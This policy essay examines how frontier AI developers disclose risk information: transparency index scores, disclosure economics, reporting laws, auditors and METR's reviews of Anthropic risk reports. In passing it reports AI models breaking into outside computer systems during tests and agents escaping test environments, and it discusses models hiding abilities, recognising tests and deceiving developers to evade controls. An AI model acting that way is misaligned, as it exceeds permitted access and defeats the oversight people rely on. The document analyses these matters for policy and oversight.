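The final average was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three years, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31, while xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each. Companies were most secretive about the properties of their training data, such as its size and languages, and answered an average of 15 percent of the questions on that topic. They answered 25 percent of the questions on usage, 26 percent on computation and 29 percent on the model's impact, but 69 percent on how they release models.

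The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The team kept only nine of the old questions unchanged, reworked 36 and wrote 55 new ones. Some became harder. For example, a vague description of what a model can do used to earn a point, but now the company must list the abilities it trained for. The mix of companies also changed. The four scored for the first time averaged 21.5, and the other nine averaged 49. Scores also differed depending on who wrote the report. The companies' own reports averaged 54 points, and the team's averaged 25. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own in 2024 but not in 2025.

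Changes on individual questions are better evidence that some companies have become more secretive. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data (1.2 trillion tokens, or word fragments) and the amount of computation it had used, but in 2025 it disclosed neither. OpenAI, which had named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power, stopped naming a supplier. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 that set out which behaviours it restricted, but released no such report for Llama 4. Wan and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate decline, however, and two companies clearly became more open. IBM's score rose from 64 to 95 and Writer's from 56 to 72, although the questions had become stricter.

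IBM's score shows that a company can answer nearly all the questions, but it is weaker evidence that a frontier developer could do so without losing much of its advantage over rivals. IBM estimated that its model cost $10 million to build, a small fraction of what a leading system costs, so IBM's methods are probably worth less to a rival than a frontier developer's.

The total score is also a poor measure of openness about safety, because a question about water use counts as much as one about dangerous abilities. Anthropic answered none of the questions on computation but 60 percent of those on risks. DeepSeek answered 44 percent on computation and 20 percent on risks. An official checking whether a model exceeded a compute threshold would therefore learn more from DeepSeek, even though Anthropic disclosed more about what its models might do wrong. The index also excludes anything a company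 tells a government in confidence. The latest edition covers models that were current in May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4, so it is a better guide to companies' disclosure habits than to their present products.

### What policymakers cannot find out

Each kind of missing information leaves a different question unanswered. The middle column gives results from the 2025 index.

| Subject | What the 13 companies published | What a policymaker still cannot tell |
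|---|---|---|
| Training data | Eight disclosed none of five basic properties of their data | Whether the company removed material about weapons, and whether it had the right to use the rest |
| Computation | Only IBM and Writer disclosed the amount used in the final training run | Whether a law with a compute threshold covers the model |
| Safety tests | Four published risk results at release, and only IBM let outsiders repeat the tests | Whether the model would do as well on a test that someone else ran |
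| Incidents | Companies answered 43 percent of the questions on monitoring after release, which include how they report incidents | How often safeguards fail, and whether several companies have had the same failure |
| Usage and harm | None gave detailed figures on how much people use its model | How many people a fault affects, and who they are |

Companies publish more about what their models can do than about what could go wrong. Twelve of the 13 released results on abilities, which help sell the product. Results on risks could help someone sue the company. Even the published scores are hard to interpret, because no company adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data. A model that saw the questions in training may score well without having the ability being tested.

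American AI companies are more likely to report misuse than Chinese ones. The American Security Project's *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (2025) covers 30 AI companies and finds that 60 percent of the American ones, and none of the Chinese ones, published detailed information on new risks involving their products or customers. But a company can describe criminals' misuse of its model more comfortably than its own staff's mistakes, so publishing such reports does not show that it is frank about those mistakes.

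Even a complete list of incidents is hard to interpret without usage figures. Suppose a company reports 100 cases in which its chatbot gave dangerous medical advice. That is one failure in 10,000 if people asked it a million medical questions, but one in 10 million if they asked a billion. A health regulator might act on the first rate and ignore the second.

### Why the market does not force companies to be open

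According to an argument economists call "unravelling", governments should not need to demand any of this. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981.

Suppose three developers sell similar AI systems to businesses. The chance that the system causes a customer serious damage within a year is 1 percent for company A, 5 percent for B and 9 percent for C. Customers know the three figures, but not which company each belongs to. If nobody publishes, they assume that each system has the average risk of 5 percent. A's risk is lower than that, so A publishes its figure. Customers now know that a silent company must be B or C, and assume a risk of 7 percent. B's risk is lower than that, so B publishes too. Only C stays silent, and customers can infer that its risk is 9 percent, so a law requiring disclosure would give them no new information.

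Real sellers often do not behave this way. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the research, treats the reasons as one of its three theoretical questions. The argument that sellers would behave this way depends on several conditions, which AI companies rarely meet.

Customers must be able to check what a company tells them. If C can put "1 percent" on its website as easily as A can, customers will ignore both claims and go back to assuming 5 percent. A company can also mislead without lying. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), a study of how hidden differences in quality affect AI markets, notes that suppliers can advertise favourable test scores and say little about limitations or safety risks.

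Disclosure also has to cost a company less than it gains. Suppose each percentage point of perceived risk costs a company $10 million a year in sales, and the evidence behind a published figure gives away secrets worth $30 million. A still publishes, because cutting its perceived risk from 5 percent to 1 percent is worth $40 million. B would gain only $20 million by going from 7 percent to 5 percent, so it keeps quiet, and customers can't tell it from C. If the secrets were worth $70 million, A would keep quiet too.

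Disclosing a danger may cost most for the company that is furthest ahead. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious flaws in widely used software. The announcement told defenders to act, but it also told competitors what Anthropic could build. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, analyses this problem with a mathematical model. A lab that has evidence of a danger issues a public warning if

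k ≤ b − K × x

where k is the cost of preparing the warning, b is its benefit to the lab, x is the chance that a rival responds by speeding up its research, and K is what the lab would lose if that happened. K is larger for an advanced lab, which has a more valuable lead to lose.

For example, suppose a warning is worth $10 million to a lab, preparing one costs between $0 and $25 million with every amount equally likely, and a rival speeds up after half of all warnings. Each speedup costs an advanced lab $8 million and a less advanced one $2 million, so the average loss per warning is $4 million for the first and $1 million for the second. The advanced lab therefore warns only if preparation costs $6 million or less, which happens 24 percent of the time. The less advanced lab warns if preparation costs $9 million or less, which happens 36 percent of the time. As a result, the public hears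 less often from the labs whose models probably matter most.

Paying labs to issue warnings makes them warn more often, but it can also make rivals speed up more often. Suppose that half of the labs with evidence of danger are advanced, and that a rival benefits from speeding up if there is at least a 40 percent chance that the lab issuing the warning is one of them. A government reward of $2 million per warning would then raise the two warning rates to about 29 and 43 percent, but the rival would speed up after 60 percent of warnings instead of 50. Ding finds that adding a confidential channel alongside public warnings can reduce this racing. These results are theoretical, and Ding acknowledges that public records cannot show whether the Mythos announcement changed OpenAI's release plans.

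Unravelling also requires outsiders to know that a company has something to disclose. Suppose that disclosure is still free and truthful for the three companies, but each has only a 50 percent chance of having tested its system. A and B still publish any result they have. A silent company has a one in four chance of being C hiding a bad result, and a three in four chance of being a company that never ran the test, whose risk is 5 percent on average. Customers therefore assume that a silent company has a risk of 6 percent, which makes C appear a third less risky than it is. The same thing can happen with AI because outsiders seldom have a full list of the tests that a company has run.

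Customers must also care about the risk. A business will pay more for a coding assistant that does not delete its files. But it has little reason to pay more for one that is less likely to help a stranger make a virus, because nearly all the victims would be other people.

The index offers some support for the idea that companies disclose more when customers want them to. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, compared with 30 for those that sell to both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers need more information because they take on some of a model's risks when they build products with it. But the first group is very small, and one of its members, Amazon, scored only 39.

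A company with a good product may prefer not to disclose information about it, even when customers care and disclosure is free. The economists Hotz and Xiao showed that better-informed customers can become more sensitive to price, which intensifies competition and lowers profits for all the competing companies.

### Good reasons for secrecy

Some information is dangerous to publish. A company that described exactly how it guards its model weights would help thieves steal them. When Anthropic announced what Mythos had found, it sent the details of unrepaired flaws privately to people who could fix them, because attackers could have used a public list immediately. Google told the index team that details of its training data could help someone "poison" the data by planting material that corrupts the model.

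Privacy is another good reason for secrecy, since people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and employers. But it justifies withholding only the conversations, not aggregate statistics about how people use a model. Anthropic has published an analysis of a million consumer conversations, so a company can release such statistics without exposing what individual users said.

The need to protect a commercial advantage is harder to assess. A company may not spend heavily on developing better training methods if rivals can copy them immediately. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adds that secrecy slows the spread of advances to geopolitical rivals. However, almost anything a company knows could be useful to a competitor. For 27 of the 100 questions in the index, Anthropic gave the same explanation, that the information was proprietary and withholding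 it protected the company's competitive advantages and intellectual property. If a reporting law accepted such a general reason, its trade-secret exemption could cover most of what the law was meant to reveal.

Companies already share some sensitive information with competitors. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes a March 2025 agreement under which members of this industry body tell one another about threats, worrying capabilities and weaknesses in their models. Competition is therefore a poor reason to keep the same information from a government.

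However, governments can leak the secrets they are given. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), a paper about the bodies that test AI for the British and American governments, warns that each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. If model weights leaked, a rival state could catch up faster or criminals could misuse them. The paper adds that a testing body that mishandles secrets may stop receiving them, particularly if it has no power to demand them or does not know what to ask for.

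Fear of lawsuits is a less public-spirited motive for secrecy. Wan and colleagues believe copyright cases discourage companies from describing their training data, and note that Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. Any company would want to avoid giving evidence to people who are suing it. Whether the public should respect that wish depends partly on whether the company broke the law, which may be impossible to establish without the information it is withholding.

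### How companies can control what others learn about risk

Withholding documents is only one way to keep people from learning about a danger. *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* (Ezell and Bucknall) draws on the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries to identify four kinds of practice that AI companies might also adopt.

A company can influence which research gets done. Tobacco companies commissioned skewed studies to dispute the health risks of smoking, according to *A relationship and not a thing* (2022), a paper on accountability for algorithms. An AI developer can get a similar result without skewing a study, because it chooses which dangers to test for and how hard its testers try, and it can leave awkward questions unexamined.

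A company that does its own research can control who sees the results. The US Environmental Protection Agency accused the chemical company DuPont of withholding what it knew about the health risks of PFOA, a substance used in making Teflon, and DuPont agreed in 2005 to pay $16.5 million to settle the claims. Scientists at technology companies generally sign broad non-disclosure agreements and need their employer's approval to publish, according to *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025). The paper also recounts how four Meta employees gave Congress internal documents to support their allegation that the company had hidden research on risks to children using its apps and virtual-reality headsets.

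A third practice is influencing how much people trust the evidence. Tobacco companies did this for decades by funding campaigns that denied smoking was harmful. An AI company can make a weak safety test look convincing by publishing the score without the method. It can also dismiss an outsider's critical finding by saying the outsider lacked full access to the model, even if the company itself refused that access.

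Finally, a company can avoid acknowledging a risk, even internally. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), OxyContin's makers learned from clinical trials that the painkiller was addictive but kept marketing it aggressively. Avoidance is hard to tell from honest doubt, as in METR's disagreement with Anthropic over the early-warning threshold.

These industries show what companies have done when the truth threatened their profits, but not how often AI developers do the same. The comparison with tobacco is also imperfect, because cigarette makers denied that their product was dangerous, while several AI companies often talk about the dangers of AI. After the Mythos announcement, OpenAI's chief executive called Anthropic's presentation "fear-based marketing". A developer can therefore have reasons to exaggerate a risk as well as to hide one. It can also warn about AI in general while saying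 little about a fault in its own product.

In the tobacco case, lawsuits eventually exposed the hidden evidence, but only after devastating damage to public health. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also concludes from this history that companies can distort public understanding even when the evidence is available. Publishing more documents would not by itself prevent such distortion.

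Ezell and Bucknall set out seven kinds of remedy, including protection for whistleblowers and compulsory experiments. Their list also includes two opposite approaches, limiting companies' confidentiality and expanding legal privileges so that staff can discuss a danger without creating evidence for a future lawsuit. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), an account of a workshop, makes a case for protecting companies that reveal a danger before they have a fix. A law could do this by preventing plaintiffs from using the disclosure as evidence, while leaving the company liable for what it did.

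### Telling protective secrecy from self-serving secrecy

AI companies have already agreed to a general principle. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, they promised to tell the public how they manage risks, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They should still share details they cannot publish with trusted bodies, such as their home governments. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) examines how this could work before a model exists. The principle is sensible, but it leaves the company to decide what is disproportionate. Four questions would help an outsider judge:

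1. Whom would publication harm, and how?
2. Could the company prevent that harm by publishing a summary or a rounded figure, or by waiting?
3. Has it given the details to somebody independent who can act on them?
4. Does it publish the same kind of information when the news is good?

The last question is useful because an outsider can often answer it without seeing the secret.

In a hypothetical test of biological risk, a developer asks 40 people with no training in biology to plan how to make a dangerous virus, and lets half of them use its model. Twelve of the 20 people with the model produce a workable plan, compared with four of the 20 without it. The developer should not publish the plans or the prompts that led to them.

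The success rates, 60 percent against 20, contain no instructions, and a policymaker can see from them that the model makes a large difference. An attacker could also learn from them which model to try, which matters if its safeguards are weak. The company could therefore inform the government immediately and publish the rates once it had strengthened the safeguards. Many of the workshop's participants wanted a similar arrangement, in which the public gets general findings and trusted technical bodies get sensitive details. Companies have made comparable statements before. According to Bengio and colleagues, several released models in 2025 with extra safeguards after tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons.

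If the company had published full figures when an earlier model made no difference, but now said even the success rates were too dangerous to reveal, its secrecy would look self-serving.

The case for keeping the size of a training run secret is harder to judge. Google told the index team that the exact amount of computation, combined with other facts about a model, could reveal its methods to competitors and help attackers reverse-engineer it. The arithmetic supports the claim about competitors. For a model of standard design, the number of operations in training is roughly six times the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens. A rival that knows a model has a trillion weights and took 10²⁶ operations to train can work out that the developer used about 17 trillion tokens. Developers spend a lot of money to learn how much data to use for a model of a given size.

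A range would reveal much less. If the company said it had used between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, the rival could conclude only that the number of tokens was between 1.7 trillion and 17 trillion. The public would still learn roughly how large the run was and, if the range did not straddle a compute threshold, whether the law applied. A developer therefore has a reasonable case for withholding the exact figure from the public, but a weak one for withholding the range. A regulator that has to enforce the threshold needs the exact figure when a model is close to it. A developer that wanted to withhold the figure from the regulator too would need a different argument, such as evidence that the agency cannot keep it confidential.

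## What reporting laws reveal and whether anyone can check it

Legislators have begun to decide some of what AI developers must disclose. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and later amended, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both deal with catastrophic risks from the largest models. The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models more widely, with extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk", roughly the risk of serious harm on a large scale. Those duties began in August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to meet them for models that were already on the market. Developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice as one way to show that they comply.

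| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Same thresholds | Extra duties for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or that the Commission designates |
| Registration | None | Large developers file a statement with a new state office | Developers notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that they will |
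| Published | Safety framework; a report with each new frontier model | Much the same | Summary of training data; under the Code, summaries of safety documents where these help to manage risk |
| Sent only to government | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use | Much the same | Full safety framework, model reports and incident reports |
| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
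| Whistleblowers | Protection for staff who handle critical safety risks; an anonymous channel inside large developers | No protection specific to AI | The EU's general whistleblower rules, since August 2026 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Hattingh (2025) points out in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* that most frontier developers were already publishing safety frameworks before any law required it. The state laws make the practice compulsory and add penalties for misleading the public. SB 53 also penalises a large developer that does not follow its own framework. But the company still writes most of the standard it has to meet, much as a meat plant does under the food safety rules.

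Officials learn more than the public does. California's incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and nobody can obtain them through a public records request. From 2027, the office will publish a yearly summary that does not identify the companies. The reporting deadlines start only when a company notices an incident, so a developer that doesn't look for incidents has none to report.

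California sets a high bar for a "critical safety incident", requiring actual harm in all but one case. The definition covers theft of a model's weights, tampering with them, or loss of control of a model, if any of these causes death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from certain dangerous uses or behaviours of a model. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

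Serious events can fall below that threshold. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' computer systems without permission. The models were taking cybersecurity tests and had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Nobody reported any deaths or injuries, and the models do not seem to have been deceiving Anthropic, so SB 53 probably did not require a report. The public knows about these cases because the company chose to publish them.

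The European Commission has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, test a model itself or through outside experts, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Code is optional, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025. A developer that does not sign must still meet the Act's requirements and show that it does so by other means.

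The US Federal Trade Commission has used its older powers over unfair and deceptive business practices. CBS News, in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026), reported that the agency had confirmed an investigation of both companies, and Axios reported that it later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The agency can demand documents that no reporting law covers, but it has to know whom to ask and what to ask for.

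Congress could also replace the state laws with a federal one. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, but an executive order cannot repeal a statute. Senators Chris Coons, a Democrat, and Katie Britt, a Republican, have proposed a transparency bill, and Anthropic circulated a draft of its own. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought the company's draft was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have displaced so much state law. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to a critic of the draft that the company had played a key role in SB 53 and had argued for a stronger version than California passed. Two federal bills with the same reporting duties could have opposite effects on how much officials learn if one adds to the state rules and the other replaces them.

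### How coverage depends on private numbers

All three sets of rules use training computation to decide which models need the most scrutiny. In December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10²⁶ operations, and that public estimates of their computation had typically been too high. The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) quotes a further remark that many had used "considerably less" and reports a clarification that the figures include reinforcement learning and other post-training.

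These models therefore fall below the threshold in California and New York. Many may still be above the EU's, which is one-tenth as high. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, for example, used half the computation needed to count as a frontier model in California and five times the amount at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

Anthropic may well be covered in California. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the forum post, noted that "most" does not rule out that the company's Mythos and Fable models used more than 10²⁶ operations. One such model is enough to make a company a frontier developer. But SB 53 requires a report at release only for frontier models, so a covered company can release most of its products without one.

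The same is true of incidents. Nesov guessed that versions 4.5 to 4.8 of Claude Opus were below the threshold, and one of the four break-ins involved an early version of Opus 4.6. If Nesov is right, California would not have required a report on that model's behaviour even if the break-in had killed somebody. Outsiders cannot check the guess, because Anthropic has not published a figure for each model.

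The outside estimates were also too high, so an agency that relied on them would have believed that the law covered more models than it did. If the agency then asked the developer, it would have received a lower number and had no independent way to check it. Kwon and Casper place this problem at the start of the regulatory process.

Even an honest developer has to decide which computation to count. California's SB 53 includes the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to the model. The EU counts computation used to improve a model before release, expressly including the creation of artificial training data. Suppose a developer spends 6 × 10²⁵ operations on pre-training, 3 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, and 2 × 10²⁵ running an older model to write practice problems for the new one. The total is 9 × 10²⁵ without the practice problems, just under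 California's threshold, but including them raises it to 1.1 × 10²⁶, just over. SB 53 does not mention artificial data, so the developer's lawyers could defend the lower figure.

Fixed thresholds become less useful as training methods improve. Kaplan credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in what models can do. If the computation needed for a given level of ability halved every year, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations at the start of 2026 would need less than 10²⁵ by the middle of 2029, below both thresholds. The Commission can adjust its threshold and can designate a model that falls below it. In California, a state department reviews the definitions every year, but changing them takes a new law. Several proposals for international agreements assume that inspectors can watch the few computing centres big enough to train dangerous models. backslashN raised the larger concern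 that lower computing requirements would mean many more centres to watch.

Other measures also have gaps. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic considers computing power among the most verifiable inputs to AI research. Inspectors can count chips, and chips draw electricity. But a chip count gives only a company's total capacity, while the legal thresholds depend on how the company divided that capacity between training runs. The loss figures that OpenAI and Anthropic have published relate more directly to ability. However, Kaplan notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a threshold based on loss would miss whatever a model learns at that stage.

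Revenue is easier to check, because tax authorities and investors want accurate figures too. Anthropic has filed for a public share offering, and the filing includes its accounts. The $500 million test in the state laws therefore gives regulators a reliable list of large companies, but they still can't tell from it which of those companies' models the laws cover.

### What a clean report is worth

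A report to a regulator is a disclosure, the developer's own statement of the facts. Verification is a check by someone who does not rely on the developer's word. A simple calculation shows how much verification can add to disclosure.

Suppose that 10 percent of new models have a serious problem, and that developers' tests find 80 percent of these problems and never raise a false alarm. Of 1,000 models, 100 would have a problem, and the tests would find 80 of them. The table shows what a regulator could learn from a report that lists no problems, depending on what developers do with the problems they find.

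| What developers do | Models with a clean report | Of those, models with a serious problem | Chance that a model with a clean report has a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report every problem | 920 | 20 | 2.2% |
| Leave out half | 960 | 60 | 6.3% |
| Leave out all | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

If developers leave out everything bad, a clean report is worthless because every model gets one. If they report everything, a clean report cuts the regulator's estimate of the risk by more than three-quarters, even though the tests are equally good in both cases.

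Better tests help much less when nobody checks the reports. If the tests found 95 percent of problems, a clean report from a fully honest developer would leave a risk of about 0.6 percent. For developers that leave out half of what they find, the better tests would lower the risk only from 6.3 to 5.5 percent. Keeping the old tests but checking these developers' reports would lower it to 2.2 percent.

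Honest developers lose out when readers of their reports can't tell who is honest. Suppose half of developers report everything, the other half report nothing bad, and a regulator doesn't know which is which. The regulator should assume that any model with a clean report has a 6.3 percent chance of a serious problem, so an honest company gets less than half the credit it deserves. Honest companies therefore have a selfish reason to want auditors, as long as the auditors check their rivals too.

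A company can overlook problems without trying to hide them. Anthropic found the first three break-ins by having an AI agent search roughly 141,000 test transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, so the company's first disclosure was incomplete, apparently by accident. Staff came across these transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator, and found the fourth break-in. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no further case as serious.

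METR (2026) found a smaller mistake in Anthropic's February risk report, which argued that the company's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a staff survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's more serious objections were that the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds up their work. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research.

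### What METR concluded from the private risk report

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026, covering the period to 15 July. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic also disclosed in the report that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for contractors' conversations for eleven months. An outsider could hardly have discovered this by testing the public product, because the filters worked there.

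Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses eight claims to make its case on misalignment. Two are that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal, and that the misalignment Anthropic knows about would do little harm. Two others are that severe misalignment affecting everything a model does is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from milder forms. The claims support each other. For example, if a model can hide its abilities, reassuring test results are weaker evidence about its aims. One limitation the report lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

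METR examined whether this case justified the "low" rating. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published the results on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to block publication or redact any part, but did neither. METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments, and none affected its conclusions.

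Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or to training that had given the models good aims. That reassurance is less durable because the models are getting more capable. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one.

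That last doubt concerns the tests themselves, which in the calculation above caught 80 percent of problems. If they caught only 20 percent, a clean report from a perfectly honest developer would lower the risk from 10 percent to 8.2 percent. An auditor could not lower it further by confirming that the developer had reported its results truthfully.

Anthropic withheld examples from the public that changed METR's view of an important part of the case. These examples, which appeared in the internal version, led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful member of the public could have reached the same overall verdict as METR while relying too heavily on the monitoring. That mistake would matter much more if a later model became capable enough to make monitoring essential.

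The review verified less than its title might suggest, because reading a company's private report lets an evaluator check the reasoning and see what the public version omits, but doesn't show whether the private report is accurate. METR got more access for its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that between 12 August and 29 October METR received test scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with researchers, although Anthropic could refuse particular requests.

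Here too the private version was less reassuring than the public one. The public risk report put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. The private report gave a central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. "Less than two" was accurate, but readers could have taken it to mean a much smaller speed-up, such as 1.2.

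Anthropic has since widened access. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that in October the company began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk team, and that it cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. The lack of a veto improves on the terms of the October review. But the right to redact can matter as much as a veto, as METR's heavily redacted November assessment shows.

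### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The US government has now asked the whole industry for something similar, on a voluntary basis. In September 2026, several companies signed commitments with President Trump, known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due.

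An auditor that a company hires depends on that company for its next contract. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied the effects of this in a two-year experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Under the usual system, plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors systematically reported readings just below the legal limit when the true readings were typically higher. For some plants, the researchers had auditors assigned at random and paid from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then cut their pollution.

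Air pollution is much easier to measure than the aims of an AI model, so a second inspector can catch a false reading with the same instrument. AI audits would be harder to check by repeating them, because two competent teams might honestly disagree. Random assignment also needs a pool of qualified auditors, and few organisations can do this work. But a government could pay auditors from a levy on developers without waiting for the pool to grow. It could also require a company to give a public reason for dismissing its auditor.

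Some critics think METR is too close to the companies to act as a check on them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR lacks independence and staff, and Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with financial auditing, where dating or having lived with someone at the audited firm would normally be a conflict of interest. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors have legal authority.

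The objection about authority seems to me harder to dismiss, but the record on independence is better than the social ties suggest.

METR has publicly called one risk report inadequate, disputed Anthropic's position on a warning threshold and told readers when redactions hid important evidence. An evaluator that only wanted to please the company would have done none of this. However, METR could do it only because Anthropic gave it access, and a less cooperative developer can refuse every evaluator unless a law or contract gives someone a right to access.

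Cotra (2026) suggests a partial remedy in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, wants evaluators to publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions, as scientists do. Outsiders would still have to trust that the evaluators were not lying, but they could judge the reasoning for themselves. A company would also find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly auditor.

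### Trade secrets and the public interest

Publishing evidence soon conflicts with protecting trade secrets. Almost any information can qualify as a trade secret if a company keeps it confidential and that confidentiality makes it commercially valuable. Hattingh lists training data, research ideas and knowledge of what does not work as examples. Even the fact that a developer has achieved a certain capability could qualify, as could a new safety-testing method if a rival could copy it after learning the basic idea.

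Hattingh examined bills in California, New York, Michigan and Illinois as they stood in September 2025. All four let developers remove trade secrets from their published safety frameworks. A developer had to describe and justify each redaction, but only as far as it could without revealing the secret. None of the bills set up a procedure for challenging a redaction. The version of SB 53 that California enacted has the same basic exemption and requires companies to keep the unredacted text for five years.

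Some legitimate redactions will still leave the public unable to understand a risk. Other redactions will cover information that a court would not accept as a trade secret. The Illinois and Michigan bills would have required a yearly audit that checked, among other things, whether the developer had followed the redaction rules. But Hattingh doubts that a private auditor chosen by the developer would have the interest or expertise to contest a borderline claim.

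Hattingh proposes a public-interest exception. A company could not use trade secrecy to withhold information that is "necessary to reasonably inform the public" about catastrophic risks or how the company manages them. It could still withhold the information on other grounds, such as national security. The company would send its redactions to the state attorney general, who could challenge them after letting the company suggest another way to inform the public. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals already require companies to justify secrecy claims and let members of the public request a review.

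The exception would be hard to apply to the November assessment. If publishing the redacted details really would speed up a race that many people consider dangerous, the public has an interest in both secrecy and disclosure. An attorney general could ask for a summary or a range instead. Someone outside the company would at least have read the original before deciding.

Legislators may find it harder to add such an exception later. The US Constitution requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property, and the courts treat trade secrets as property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency's publication of a pesticide maker's data could be a taking if the government had promised confidentiality, but not if the company had submitted the data after a new law allowed disclosure. In 2002, an appeals court went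 further and struck down a law on publishing the ingredients of tobacco products, partly because companies had traditionally been able to keep them secret. Hattingh worries that today's unqualified exemptions will give AI developers a similar expectation of secrecy. A state could reduce the legal risk by offering a benefit in return for disclosure, such as protection from some lawsuits.

### Cost, leaks and box-ticking

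Reporting and audits require only modest spending from the companies concerned, though companies object to the cost. Six auditors at $500,000 each would cost $3 million a year, which is 0.6 percent of revenue for a company that only just meets the $500 million threshold and far less for the leading developers. The time of people who understand the systems is scarcer than money. A safety researcher who spends an hour explaining a test to an auditor can't spend that hour improving it. Governments therefore have good reason to accept the same documents where their rules overlap, and to concentrate audits on the claims that matter most.

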